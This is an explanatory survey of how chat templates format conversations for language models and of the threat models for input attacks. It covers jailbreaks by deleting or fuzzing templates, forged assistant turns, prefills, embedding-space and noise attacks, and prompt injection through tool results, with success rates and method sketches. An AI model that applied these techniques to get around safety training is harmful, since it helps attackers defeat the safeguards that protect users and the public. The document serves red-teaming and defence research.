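# Who controls the prompt: threat models for input attacks on language models, and what chat templates protect

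## How a conversation becomes the text a model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An input attack is an attempt to make the model misbehave using only the text it takes in. The attacker might want help that the company behind the model trained it to refuse, or might want to misuse another person's assistant. Many published attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), can write any part of the text the model takes in, or both. Most people who use a chatbot can do neither. They type a message, and a server adds text in a fixed format around it, following a rule called a chat template. How much this protects the model depends on what the server adds and who can write the text that goes inside the template.

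### Tokens and next-token prediction

A tokenizer, a small program that comes with the model, cuts text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". It also gives a rule of thumb that a token covers three to four characters of English. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of values, for each token number and computes with these vectors.

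That arithmetic gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes these probabilities as a distribution $p_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid x_{1:n})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $x_{1:n}$ is the sequence of $n$ tokens so far. The serving software picks a token $x_{n+1}$ from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The software stops when the model produces a token that marks an end, or when the answer reaches a length limit. It usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

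Before it is trained on conversations, a language model simply continues whatever text it receives. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has an example from Llama 4, a family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run). Given the start of a list pairing English fruit names with French ones, the model continues the list. Chat models work the same way, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open-weight models. Their developers have trained them further on text formatted as conversations, and a chat model's reply continues a transcript that stops where the assistant's turn begins.

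### Special tokens, roles and the template

To turn a conversation into one sequence, a developer has to mark where each message starts and stops, and whose message it is. Developers do this with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that they reserve for structure and that the tokenizer never splits or merges with neighbouring text (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025, *MetaBreak*). Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 entries. All are ordinary pieces of text except three, which mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. A person can type characters that look like one of these markers, but the model receives the real marker only if the server converts those characters into it.

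Each turn also has a role, usually system (standing instructions), user (the person's messages), assistant (the model's own messages) or tool (the output of a program the model has called, such as a web search). Companies assign these roles differently. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, only OpenAI writes system messages, and customers who build applications write "developer" messages. With Qwen or Llama, whoever sets up the application normally writes the system message.

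Developers train models to rank instructions by role. In OpenAI's ranking, system messages override developer messages, which override user messages. Assistant and tool messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document that sets out this ranking. Nothing in the ordinary design of a language model enforces the ranking, because every token arrives in the same sequence and any of them can influence what comes next.

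The chat template is the rule or small program that turns the list of messages into that sequence, and the result is the formatted prompt. OpenAI published one such format, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in March 2023. Earlier GPT models had taken unstructured text. The new ones took a list of messages, although, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* notes, the input still reached the model as tokens. In an early description of the format, copied on GitHub in *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023), OpenAI argued that ChatML shows the model the source of each piece of text and so offers a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" the smuggling of instructions into a prompt. It also warned that if an application writes the whole conversation as one plain string, a user can inject structure by typing the markers.

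ChatML is one of many chat formats. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One encloses user messages in a pair of instruction markers, while the other uses a separate marker for each speaker. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

### A prompt, span by span

For example, if a bookshop writes one standing instruction for the assistant on its website and a customer asks one question, the formatted prompt in a ChatML-style template has seven spans.

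| Span | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-turn token, the word "system", a line break | Template |
| 2 | "You are the support assistant of a bookshop." | The bookshop, as builder of the application |
| 3 | End-of-turn token, a line break | Template |
| 4 | Start-of-turn token, the word "user", a line break | Template |
| 5 | "When will my order arrive?" | The customer |
| 6 | End-of-turn token, a line break | Template |
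| 7 | Start-of-turn token, the word "assistant", a line break | Template |

Jiang and colleagues have a compact notation for this. Let $b$ be the start-of-turn token, $e$ the end-of-turn token, $r$ a role label and $m$ a message, and let $\oplus$ join sequences end to end. Their formula covers a single user message; with the bookshop's system message in front, and leaving out the line breaks, it becomes

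$$x = b \oplus r_{\text{system}} \oplus m_{\text{system}} \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_{\text{user}} \oplus m_{\text{user}} \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_{\text{assistant}}.$$

The last two terms are the assistant header, span 7 in the table. The header opens an assistant turn and leaves it empty, so the most likely continuation is the assistant's answer. Callers can switch off the header in Hugging Face's library, but according to the guide, the model may then continue the user's message instead of replying to it. When the header is present, the model writes an answer and then generates an end-of-turn token, at which point the software stops.

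The template supplies the role words in spans 1, 4 and 7, but it copies those in spans 1 and 4 from labels that the bookshop's software attached to the messages, a step the table omits. The customer never saw these labels.

### From the application to the model

The customer's question goes through several steps before it becomes span 5. The application on the bookshop's website holds the standing instruction and the conversation so far. It adds the new question, puts everything into a list of messages, each with a role, and sends the list to the host, the party that runs the model on its servers. The application does this through the host's API, the interface that lets other programs reach the model. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for customers of the company's API, includes sample code that sends such a list, with "developer" and "user" as labels and no special tokens. Once the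 host receives the list, its software applies the template, the tokenizer converts the result into numbers, and the model begins to predict. The software then removes the markers from the output and returns an assistant message to the application.

In server-side wrapping, the template runs on the host's machine, so the caller supplies messages and never handles the formatted prompt. Open-weight models usually come with software that does the same job. OpenAI publishes a library that renders conversations into tokens for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but people who reach the models through serving software such as Ollama or vLLM do not need to deal with the format, because that software handles it.

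The model retains nothing between requests, so the template formats the whole conversation again for each new question, including the earlier answers. In many services, the application sends those answers back in the message list. OpenAI lets its API customers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages the model never produced. The assistant label in a formatted prompt therefore shows the role the caller assigned to the text, which could have come from any source.

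Five parties have a hand in all this:

- The model developer trains the model and normally writes its template.
- The host runs the model, and may or may not be the company that trained it.
- The application builder writes the standing instructions and the software around the model. (OpenAI's documents call this party the "developer", which is easy to confuse with the company that trained the model.)
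- The end user types the questions.
- The author of outside content writes something that the assistant later reads, such as a web page, an email or a product review.

One party can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also builds the application. Zhu and colleagues describe aggregators such as Poe, which offer models from many developers through one interface. A hobbyist who runs downloaded weights on a good graphics card is application developer, host and user at once. These arrangements look the same from inside the conversation. OpenAI notes that a model behind an API cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the application builder.

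Unlike the other parties, whoever writes the outside content needs no account with anyone. Suppose the bookshop's assistant can look up a parcel on the courier's website. The model writes a lookup request in an agreed form, the application fetches the page and adds its text to the conversation as a new message, and the template renders the whole conversation again. Llama 4's format gives the result a header with the role word "ipython". Qwen's template puts it in a turn with the *user's* role, between a pair of text tags marking it as a tool result. In both formats, whoever wrote the courier's page has now written part of the formatted prompt.

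### Attacks and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. Prompt injection uses instructions in material the model processes, such as the courier's page, to divert the model from its user's task. The user is typically the victim. Some writers call both "prompt injection", but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injection.

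An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and so can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Both terms describe what the attacker knows, not which spans of the prompt the attacker can write. Vassilev and colleagues also treat an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as separate dimensions.

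Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it gets the result they count as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the common version for $n$ requests with up to $K$ tries each:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right].$$

Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. A request counts as broken if any of its tries succeeds. $J$ and $K$ are free choices, and each can change the result a lot.

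Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. The figure fell to 2.7% when another language model graded whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. Much of the gap seems to come from answers that neither refuse nor help. For example, 31 of one model's 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. But the language-model judge was more lenient than a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, on an attack that hides requests in science fiction. The language-model judge counted 37.3% of those attempts as successes, while the classifier counted none.

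The number of tries matters about as much. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the plain requests, without any attack, a hundred times each at an ordinary randomness setting. In their main benchmark, these requests had scored zero on Llama 2 under all three judges. After a hundred tries, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases and 50% by the language-model judge, although some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. The study used old or small models and only 50 requests, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. But attacks reported at 90% and 40% in two different papers may well be equally strong if the papers used different judges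 or allowed different numbers of tries.

Even with both of those fixed, a success rate doesn't show how much of the prompt the attacker wrote. A researcher who runs a model on a laboratory machine can write all seven spans of the bookshop's prompt, including the special tokens, while the customer typed only the fifth. The next question is which spans each party can write.

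## Knowing the weights and controlling the input

Researchers often extend the terms white-box and black-box to cover what an attacker can do to a model as well as what the attacker knows. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, lists retraining the model as a white-box attack. Its middle category, "gray-box", is for attackers who see a few extra signals, such as the probabilities of output tokens, but it also includes attacks that change the generation settings. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) uses "gray-box" for attacks that write the opening of the model's answer, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

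Knowing a model's weights and controlling its input can be entirely separate powers. Suppose an attacker runs a small open-weight model, uses its gradients to find a string that breaks refusals, and pastes the string into someone else's chatbot. The attacker needed the weights of the first model but only a text box on the second. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that such strings have worked on much larger closed models. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) broke six models by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. Their attack uses no gradients or knowledge of the weights, but it requires access to a stage of the computation after the text box.

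### Spans and forms

Let $T$ be the chat template. The formatted prompt is then

$$x = T(s, h, u, a),$$

where $s$ is the system message, $h$ is the history (earlier turns, including the results of tools), $u$ is the latest user message and $a$ is a prefill, text placed at the start of the model's own answer. In the bookshop's prompt $h$ and $a$ were empty, and the customer wrote only $u$.

Input control has two parts: the set of spans in $x$ that the attacker writes, and the form in which the attacker may write them. An attacker may be able to supply text, token numbers or vectors, which are the successive stages of a model's input. The tokenizer splits text in its usual way. Some interfaces accept token numbers directly, so the caller can choose any sequence of vocabulary entries. The software normally looks up each token's vector in a table that comes with the model, but vLLM's *Prompt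 Embedding Inputs* explains that the model can also process vectors that match no token. Within a given span, each form includes the one before it, since every text has token numbers and every token number has a vector. Vectors allow far more choices than token numbers. Qwen's vocabulary offers about 150,000 choices for each position, while a vector in Google's Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 values, and an attacker can adjust each of them separately.

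| Level | Spans the attacker writes | Form | Known attacks | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | Part of a tool result in $h$ | Text | Instructions planted in a web page | No weights |
| One user message | $u$ | Text | A jailbreak copied from social media | No weights |
| | | | A string found with gradients | Weights of the target or of a similar model |
| Whole message list | $s$, $h$ and $u$ | Text with role labels | A made-up earlier answer by the assistant | No weights |
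| Prefill | $a$ | Text | A made-up safety check that approves the request | No weights |
| Raw string | All of $x$ | Text in which typed markers become special tokens | Forged turns; a prompt without its template | The template |
| Token numbers | All of $x$ | Any vocabulary entries | Familiar words cut into unusual tokens | The tokenizer, and a way to compare candidates |
| Embedding vectors | All of $x$, or message contents only | Any vectors | Vectors optimised with gradients | Weights |
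| | | | Random noise | No weights |

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) describes an attack that uses a made-up earlier answer. When the caller sends the conversation back with each request, the attacker can add an assistant message that discusses the forbidden subject and offers to go into detail, then reply "yes".

*Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) presents the attack with unusual tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, but the same letters can also be split into other tokens, which the model still largely understands. Some of these splits get past a model's safety training. An attacker can't enter them through a text box, because the tokenizer would split the text the usual way.

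### When a result at one level carries over to another

Let $C$ be the set of inputs an attacker can produce. For a harmful request $q$, let $V(C)$ be the chance of success with the best input in that set, with the answer $y$ and the judge $J$ as before:

$$V(C) = \max_{x \in C} \Pr\left[J(q, y) = 1 \mid x\right].$$

If $C_1$ lies inside $C_2$, then $V(C_1) \le V(C_2)$. A model that resists every input in the larger set also resists every input in the smaller one, provided the model, any filters around it and the judge stay the same. A model that fails on the larger set may still resist every input in the smaller one, because the weaker attacker may be unable to write the input that broke it.

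The attacker's knowledge doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how quickly the attacker finds a good input, and so how close a real attack comes to $V(C)$. Any one attack gives only a lower bound on $V(C)$, because a better attack may exist. So a defender's report that a model survived a powerful attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds.

The inference also needs one level to contain the other, and the table is not a ladder. Several pairs of levels fail this condition:

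- The author of a web page cannot write the user's question, and the user cannot write the web page. Resistance to jailbreaks in the user's message is therefore no guarantee against prompt injection.
- A service can let callers rewrite the history and still reject an unfinished assistant turn. Control of the message list then does not include a prefill.
- A raw string includes everything a message list can express only if the server converts typed markers into special tokens. Otherwise the caller can imitate a turn but cannot produce a real one.
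- Vectors inside a single user message can take values that no text produces. But the author of a raw string can leave out the system message or the assistant header, which someone confined to the user message cannot do.

Levels can also overlap. *Dialogue Injection Attack* describes putting a made-up exchange inside one user message so that the model treats it as real conversation history. When this works, an attacker who controls only one text box has much of the power of someone who controls the message list.

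### A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

More control doesn't always help an attacker in practice. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism, and they sent everything through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused all of the direct requests. Three attacks then got past it almost every time:

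| Attack | What the attacker writes | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that simulates an unrestricted test mode | User message | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| A made-up user identity with special authorisation | User and system messages | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| A made-up safety assessment at the start of the answer | User message, system message and prefill | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

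Extra control did not help the attacker here. The slightly lower rates in the second and third rows don't contradict the inequality, since an attacker with all three kinds of access could leave the other fields alone and send the public jailbreak. That jailbreak also took less time, although its 15 minutes exclude the work of writing it. Someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. A host could not have stopped it by denying callers control of the system message and the prefill.

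However, this test couldn't have shown a benefit from extra control, because the attack with the least control already succeeded every time. The three attacks also differ in content, not only in access. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping an attack's content fixed and changing only how it reaches the model. On every model tested, the attack succeeded more often as a conversation with separate turns than as the same words in a single user message. The single message still succeeded far more often than a bare request, averaging 73.5% under a looser criterion and 29.0% under a stricter one. From these two results, I think extra control helps when the simpler attack sometimes fails, which it never did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

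### Embedding-space attacks

The scheme's extreme case is an attacker who writes vectors. Researchers call this an embedding-space attack, after the embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, describe the standard method. The attacker picks a target $y$, usually an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help, and appends some extra vectors to the request. The attacker then runs the model, measures how unlikely it finds the target, and computes how a small change to each value in the extra vectors would affect that. Every value moves a small step in the helpful direction, and the process repeats:

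$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}\left(F(e \,\|\, e_{\text{adv}}^{t}),\, y\right)\right).$$

Here $e$ holds the vectors of the request, $e_{\text{adv}}^{t}$ holds the extra vectors after $t$ steps, and $\|$ joins the two. $F$ is the model, whose weights stay fixed. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the target is unlikely, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The vectors have continuous values, so the attack can change them in small steps. A search over text is much slower because it can only swap one token for another.

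In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues got Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to produce the target opening for every request in a standard set, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. A model that starts by agreeing usually continues, although some answers broke down into repetition. The 2024 paper tested four open-weight models and reported success rates of 99.4% or more for vectors fitted to a single request. These rates are cumulative, meaning that a request counts as broken if any answer during the fitting succeeded. In one case, judging only the answer at the step where the target first appeared lowered the rate from 100% to 68.5%. Schwinn and colleagues also fitted one set of vectors to half of the requests and tested it on the other half, with close to 100% cumulative success.

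Newer defences have not closed this gap. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, train a model to process a harmful instruction internally as it would a harmless one. To measure their defence usefully, they had to weaken the embedding attack by ignoring any gradient component below a tiny threshold, which in effect sets a minimum step size. Without this restriction, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". They also varied the share of each vector the attacker could change, from 1/32 (112 of the 3,584 values in Gemma 2 9B) to all of it, but found only the minimum step essential. Limiting how far the vectors could move would not have helped much, because successful attacks barely changed their length or direction.

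Even with the minimum step in place, the attack succeeded against the standard Gemma 2 9B 95.3% of the time. The strongest version of the new defence reduced this to 49.2%. Circuit Breakers, an older defence that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content, reduced it only to 93.7%. PEZ, an attack that also uses gradients but rounds its vectors to real tokens, succeeded 57.1% of the time against the standard model, 22.2% against Circuit Breakers and 1.5% against the new defence. (People judged the PEZ answers and a language model judged the others, so the gaps between the two attacks are approximate.) Circuit Breakers cut the success of PEZ by more than half, which a test using only the first attack would have missed.

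A low success rate for an embedding attack can also mislead. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Qwen-3 8B that they had trained to assign low probability to harmful answers. An embedding attack succeeded 33.1% of the time, averaged over several judges, while a text attacker that learned from its failures succeeded 74.0% of the time. The text attacker could also choose up to 50 characters of the model's answer, so some of its inputs were not available to the embedding attack. The goals differed too, since the embedding attack aimed to produce a particular opening and the text attacker trained directly on a judge's scores. The text attacker did better in most of their comparisons, but not against Circuit Breakers on Llama-3 8B, where it succeeded 47.4% of the time and the embedding attack succeeded 51.8% of the time.

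Developers of defences have run into the same limit. Training a model against embedding attacks takes little compute and also makes it more resistant to text attacks, but *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding some text attacks to the training improves the results further. This implies that training against embedding attacks alone does not secure every possible vector.

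The noise attack shows how little an attacker with this level of control needs to know. Dubey and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and drew fresh noise for each attempt. Without noise, Llama-3.1-8B gave an unsafe answer to 8% of the requests when each was run 20 times. With noise, it gave unsafe answers to all of them within 16 runs. Appended vectors optimised with gradients reached 58% on the same model, and an improved gradient search over text reached 44%. All six models eventually answered every request, although one request to Qwen2.5-1.5B took 160 runs. The scoring was fairly generous to the attack, since a partial answer counted as unsafe and one success was enough. The attacker has to find the right amount of noise for each model, but can do this by trial and error.

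### Vectors from a remote caller

Callers of a hosted model normally send text, and the server looks up the embedding vectors. Schwinn and colleagues cited this in 2023 as a reason researchers had mostly ignored embedding attacks, and they presented the attack as a danger from people who run open-weight models themselves. Images are a partial exception because a model that accepts them takes continuous values from the caller, which introduces some of the same weaknesses.

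But a host can choose to accept vectors. In vLLM, this option is off unless the operator starts the server with a particular flag. The documentation warns: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" The reason it gives is that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine, not that they could enable jailbreaks. vLLM also had a more serious bug. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1 loaded these vectors unsafely, so a caller could crash the server and potentially run code on it.

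Hosts have a legitimate reason to turn the option on. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to its serving software, recommends it for privacy because a proxy converts a customer's text into vectors and the inference server never receives the words. If the proxy accepts only text, the person typing has no control over the vectors. In NVIDIA's design, though, the proxy can accept either text or vectors. An operator who wants to limit the option to trusted customers also has to check every route into the server. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that an API key protects the main routes but not another that leads to the same inference functions.

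Neither vLLM nor NVIDIA names a public service that accepts vectors from strangers, so such services are probably rare. If a host did offer one, the most likely attacker would be someone who wanted to use a model too large to run at home. That person would struggle to compute the model's gradients, but the noise attack requires only the embedding table, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. It is unknown whether noise works on models that large, as the largest that Dubey and colleagues tested had 9 billion parameters.

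How much of the prompt such a caller controls depends on the route. On vLLM's chat route, the caller can put vectors inside any message, next to ordinary text, and the server wraps the template around them. These can include the vectors of special tokens, which are also rows in the embedding table, so the caller can end the user's turn early and open another. The assistant header and the markers that the server adds around the message stay in place. On the completions route, vLLM applies no template to the vectors. The caller is supposed to build the whole formatted prompt before converting it to vectors, but can leave the template out.

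## How far a model's refusals depend on the template

Chat models often comply with a harmful request sent as bare text, without the template's markers, role words or assistant header, even when they would refuse the same request inside the template. Developers teach refusal with example conversations, nearly all in the model's own template, so the model learns to refuse partly in response to that format. Jiang and colleagues point out that the template is a rule for the model, not for the user, who can ignore it if the interface allows. Users can do this if they run the model themselves or have access to a raw completion endpoint, which passes the caller's string to the model without applying a template.

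### Removing or replacing the template

Jiang and colleagues call this a format mismatch attack. In their notation, the attacker sends

$$x' = b' \oplus r'_{\text{user}} \oplus m \oplus e' \oplus b' \oplus r'_{\text{assistant}},$$

where the primes mark parts of the template that the attacker has changed or deleted. The message $m$ stays the same. If the attacker deletes everything else, $x'$ is just $m$.

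They tried three versions on open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One deleted the template, one replaced it with ChatML, and one replaced it with the template of Vicuna, an early open chat model, which labels the speakers in plain capital letters. The requests were the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set. A moderator model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers:

| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
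|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (its own) |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Deleting the template raised the success rate on every model. Replacing it with ChatML's template did far less, except on Vicuna. Of the other three models, two refused nearly as often as with their own template, and Mistral refused more often. This is surprising because ChatML's markers are not special tokens for any of these models. Their tokenizers split the markers into ordinary pieces of text, so the models received text that only looked like a conversation. The tokenizer can't explain Vicuna's different result, since Vicuna and Llama-2 share a vocabulary and split the markers identically.

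The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Without a template, Vicuna's rate was 90.6% when Jiang and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but 40.4% when they used the moderator model. Perhaps half of Vicuna's answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

They also measured how the missing template changes the model's predictions. For 50 requests, they compared the probability of a chosen harmful answer with and without the template. Over the first ten tokens, deleting the template raised this probability by a factor of about $10^{10}$ on average, which works out at roughly tenfold per token. (A few very large ratios could dominate an average like this.)

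Deleting the template also makes other jailbreaks more effective. GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on jailbreaks that people have written, succeeded against Llama-2 7.3% of the time with the template and 83.3% without it. The success rate of ArtPrompt, which writes the telltale words as ASCII art, rose from 5.8% to 94.0%. A defender who tests jailbreaks only with the template could therefore badly underestimate how often they succeed without it.

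One hosted model, GPT-3.5, was also vulnerable. Microsoft's Azure service let callers write the whole prompt, and deleting the template raised the attack's success rate from 6.3% to 76.9%. Jiang and colleagues could not run the attack on Gemini or Claude because those models' APIs did not let callers change the template.

### Searching for a more effective template

Deleting a model's chat template often damages its answers. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3-8B. With its normal template, the model refused a harmful question. With no template, it repeated a meaningless phrase, which is no use to an attacker. With the paper's altered template, it gave a harmful answer.

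Researchers used fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of automatically altered inputs, to find templates that weaken a model's refusals. The program starts from the model's default template and replaces one or more parts with text generated by a language model. It then tests the new template on harmful requests and on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Templates that get more harmful answers without lowering the model's accuracy become starting points for further changes. The search ran for 100 rounds on each of twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

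The average success rate was 98.2%, while accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by only 1.1%. Direct requests had succeeded less than 3% of the time on eleven of the models. However, the 98.2% includes every request that succeeded with any of the five best templates. The single best template for each model averaged 90.5%, and it was chosen by a search scored on the same requests. Answers were judged using a list of phrases, which wrongly marked about 8% of harmless answers as successes when Shen and colleagues compared it with human labels.

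The headline figure also covers much more than format. The program could write a hostile system message, invent earlier conversation, or start the model's answer with words of agreement. Shen and colleagues tested each kind of change separately on Llama-2 7B, which makes it possible to pick out the structural ones:

| Part the program could change | Success with the best template |
|---|---|
| Role markers | 27.3% |
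| Delimiters (the markers between messages) | 55.2% |
| System message | 28.8% |
| Earlier messages | 60.4% |
| Opening of the answer | 55.6% |
| All five | 95.6% |

Changing only the delimiters made the model comply with more than half of the requests, all of which it had refused with its default template. The effect was much larger than the one Jiang and colleagues got by swapping in a whole foreign template, probably because the program could choose the best of 100 attempts. A model may keep refusing under a few unfamiliar formats and still comply under one that a search can find.

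Shen and colleagues also repeated the deletion test on six models. It succeeded 73.1% of the time on DeepSeek-7B and 67.1% on Llama-3-8B, so the nonsense in their example was not Llama-3's usual response. On Qwen2.5-7B it succeeded only 5.8% of the time, but that model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 22.7% without the template, so some of its apparent safety may have been incoherence. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers less often with no template (12.5%) than with either replacement (56.7% and 37.5%). This is odd because one of the replacements was ChatML, the format Qwen's own template follows. The result may partly reflect how the test was set up.

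### Where the decision to refuse forms

As a model processes a prompt, it computes internal values at each token's position, and components called attention heads carry information only from earlier positions to later ones. The markers before the user's message therefore can't hold information about it, but the end-of-turn token and the assistant header after it can. In the bookshop's prompt, these are spans 6 and 7, the last spans the model processes before it answers.

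In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this final stretch in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and compared where the attention heads drew their information from. With harmful requests, many heads shifted from the user's words towards the template. One head in Llama-3-8B, for example, shifted from the word "tea" to the word "assistant" in the header.

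A shift in attention doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so they also intervened. They ran the model on a harmful request and replaced the internal values at some positions with values from a harmless request. The effect of the replacement is

$$\text{IE} = m\left(x_{\text{harmful}} \mid \text{do}(r = r_{\text{harmless}})\right) - m\left(x_{\text{harmful}}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for the replaced values and $m$ is a score for how inclined the model is to comply, which they read from its last internal state. Replacing values at the template's positions in a few important heads raised the score sharply. Replacing them at the positions of the request itself had little effect, even though those positions hold the harmful words.

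Leong and colleagues built the score from the difference between harmless and harmful requests, so it could be measuring how harmless the request seems instead of what the model will do. To check, they made similar replacements while the model wrote full answers. With the user's words unchanged, the models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, or more often. The difference was largest on the Llama-3 models, which had resisted the jailbreaks best. A remote caller can't do the same, because the intervention needs access to the model's internals. But jailbreaks in ordinary text seem to work partly through the same positions. On Llama-3-8B, successful jailbreaks weakened the signs of harmfulness throughout the final part of the template, while in failed ones those signs recovered in the model's middle layers.

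These experiments fit the format-mismatch results, although Leong and colleagues did not delete any templates. Deleting the template removes the positions where the decision whether to refuse normally forms, while replacing it leaves other tokens between the request and the answer, where the decision may still partly form.

### Refusals that survive without the template

Llama-2's safety depends only partly on the template. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, it still gave no harmful answer to 87% of the bare requests. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found an even smaller effect when they replaced Llama-2's instruction markers with a minimal plain-text template. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.19% with or without the markers, but on a harder set of 400 requests, from categories where models tend to fail, it rose from 2.75% to 11.75%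 without them. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Lyu and colleagues kept some text around the request and counted only answers with the worst possible harmfulness score.

*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that some base models, which have not yet been trained on conversations, also refuse requests. But the Qwen base model received its requests in Qwen's chat template, so its refusals could still be a response to a familiar conversational layout. Gemma 2 9B's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense.

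Models seem to learn to recognise harmful requests with or without the template, but they are much more likely to refuse when it is present. The size of this effect varies widely between models, and a developer can't infer it from how well a model refuses with its template. Llama-2 and Llama-3 both scored 0% with their own templates, but 12.7% and 50.0% without them.

### Other effects of training on one format

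The link between training and format also matters to companies that adapt a model. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. When they used the same basic chat template for this training and for testing, the success rate of harmful requests in the harder set rose from 2.75% to 11.00%. With a template that included a system message urging safety, it rose from zero to 18.08%. The mathematics training had apparently changed how the model behaved in the format that used to trigger its refusals.

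Lyu and colleagues' remedy is to leave the safety message out during the extra training and add it only when the model goes into service. This cut the attack success rate to 1.08%, while the model scored 30.00% on the mathematics test instead of 33.51%. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, with an attack success rate of 27.00% when the safety message was present throughout and 4.50% when it appeared only in service. The method depends on server-side wrapping, because the company has to ensure that every request includes the safety message. When they trained the model with the basic template and tested it without Llama-2's instruction markers, the attack success rate was 34.08%.

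Training can tie memorized text to a template, as well as refusals. Barbero and colleagues (2025) got models to reproduce training data by prompting them with only the opening of a template. When the transcript stops where a user's message should begin, the model has to generate that message itself, and it probably draws on the conversations it was trained on. This harms the developer, or anyone whose private text is in the training data. Refusals would not help because the attacker doesn't have to ask for anything harmful.

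### Countermeasures and their cost

Jiang and colleagues tried to repair Vicuna with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks paired with the right responses. They trained it on 60% of the AdvBench requests, in versions with altered templates and with words of agreement already placed in the model's answer, and tested it on the rest. After 20 passes through the training data, no format-mismatch attack succeeded, but Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary helpfulness scored out of 10, fell from 6.28 to 6.02.

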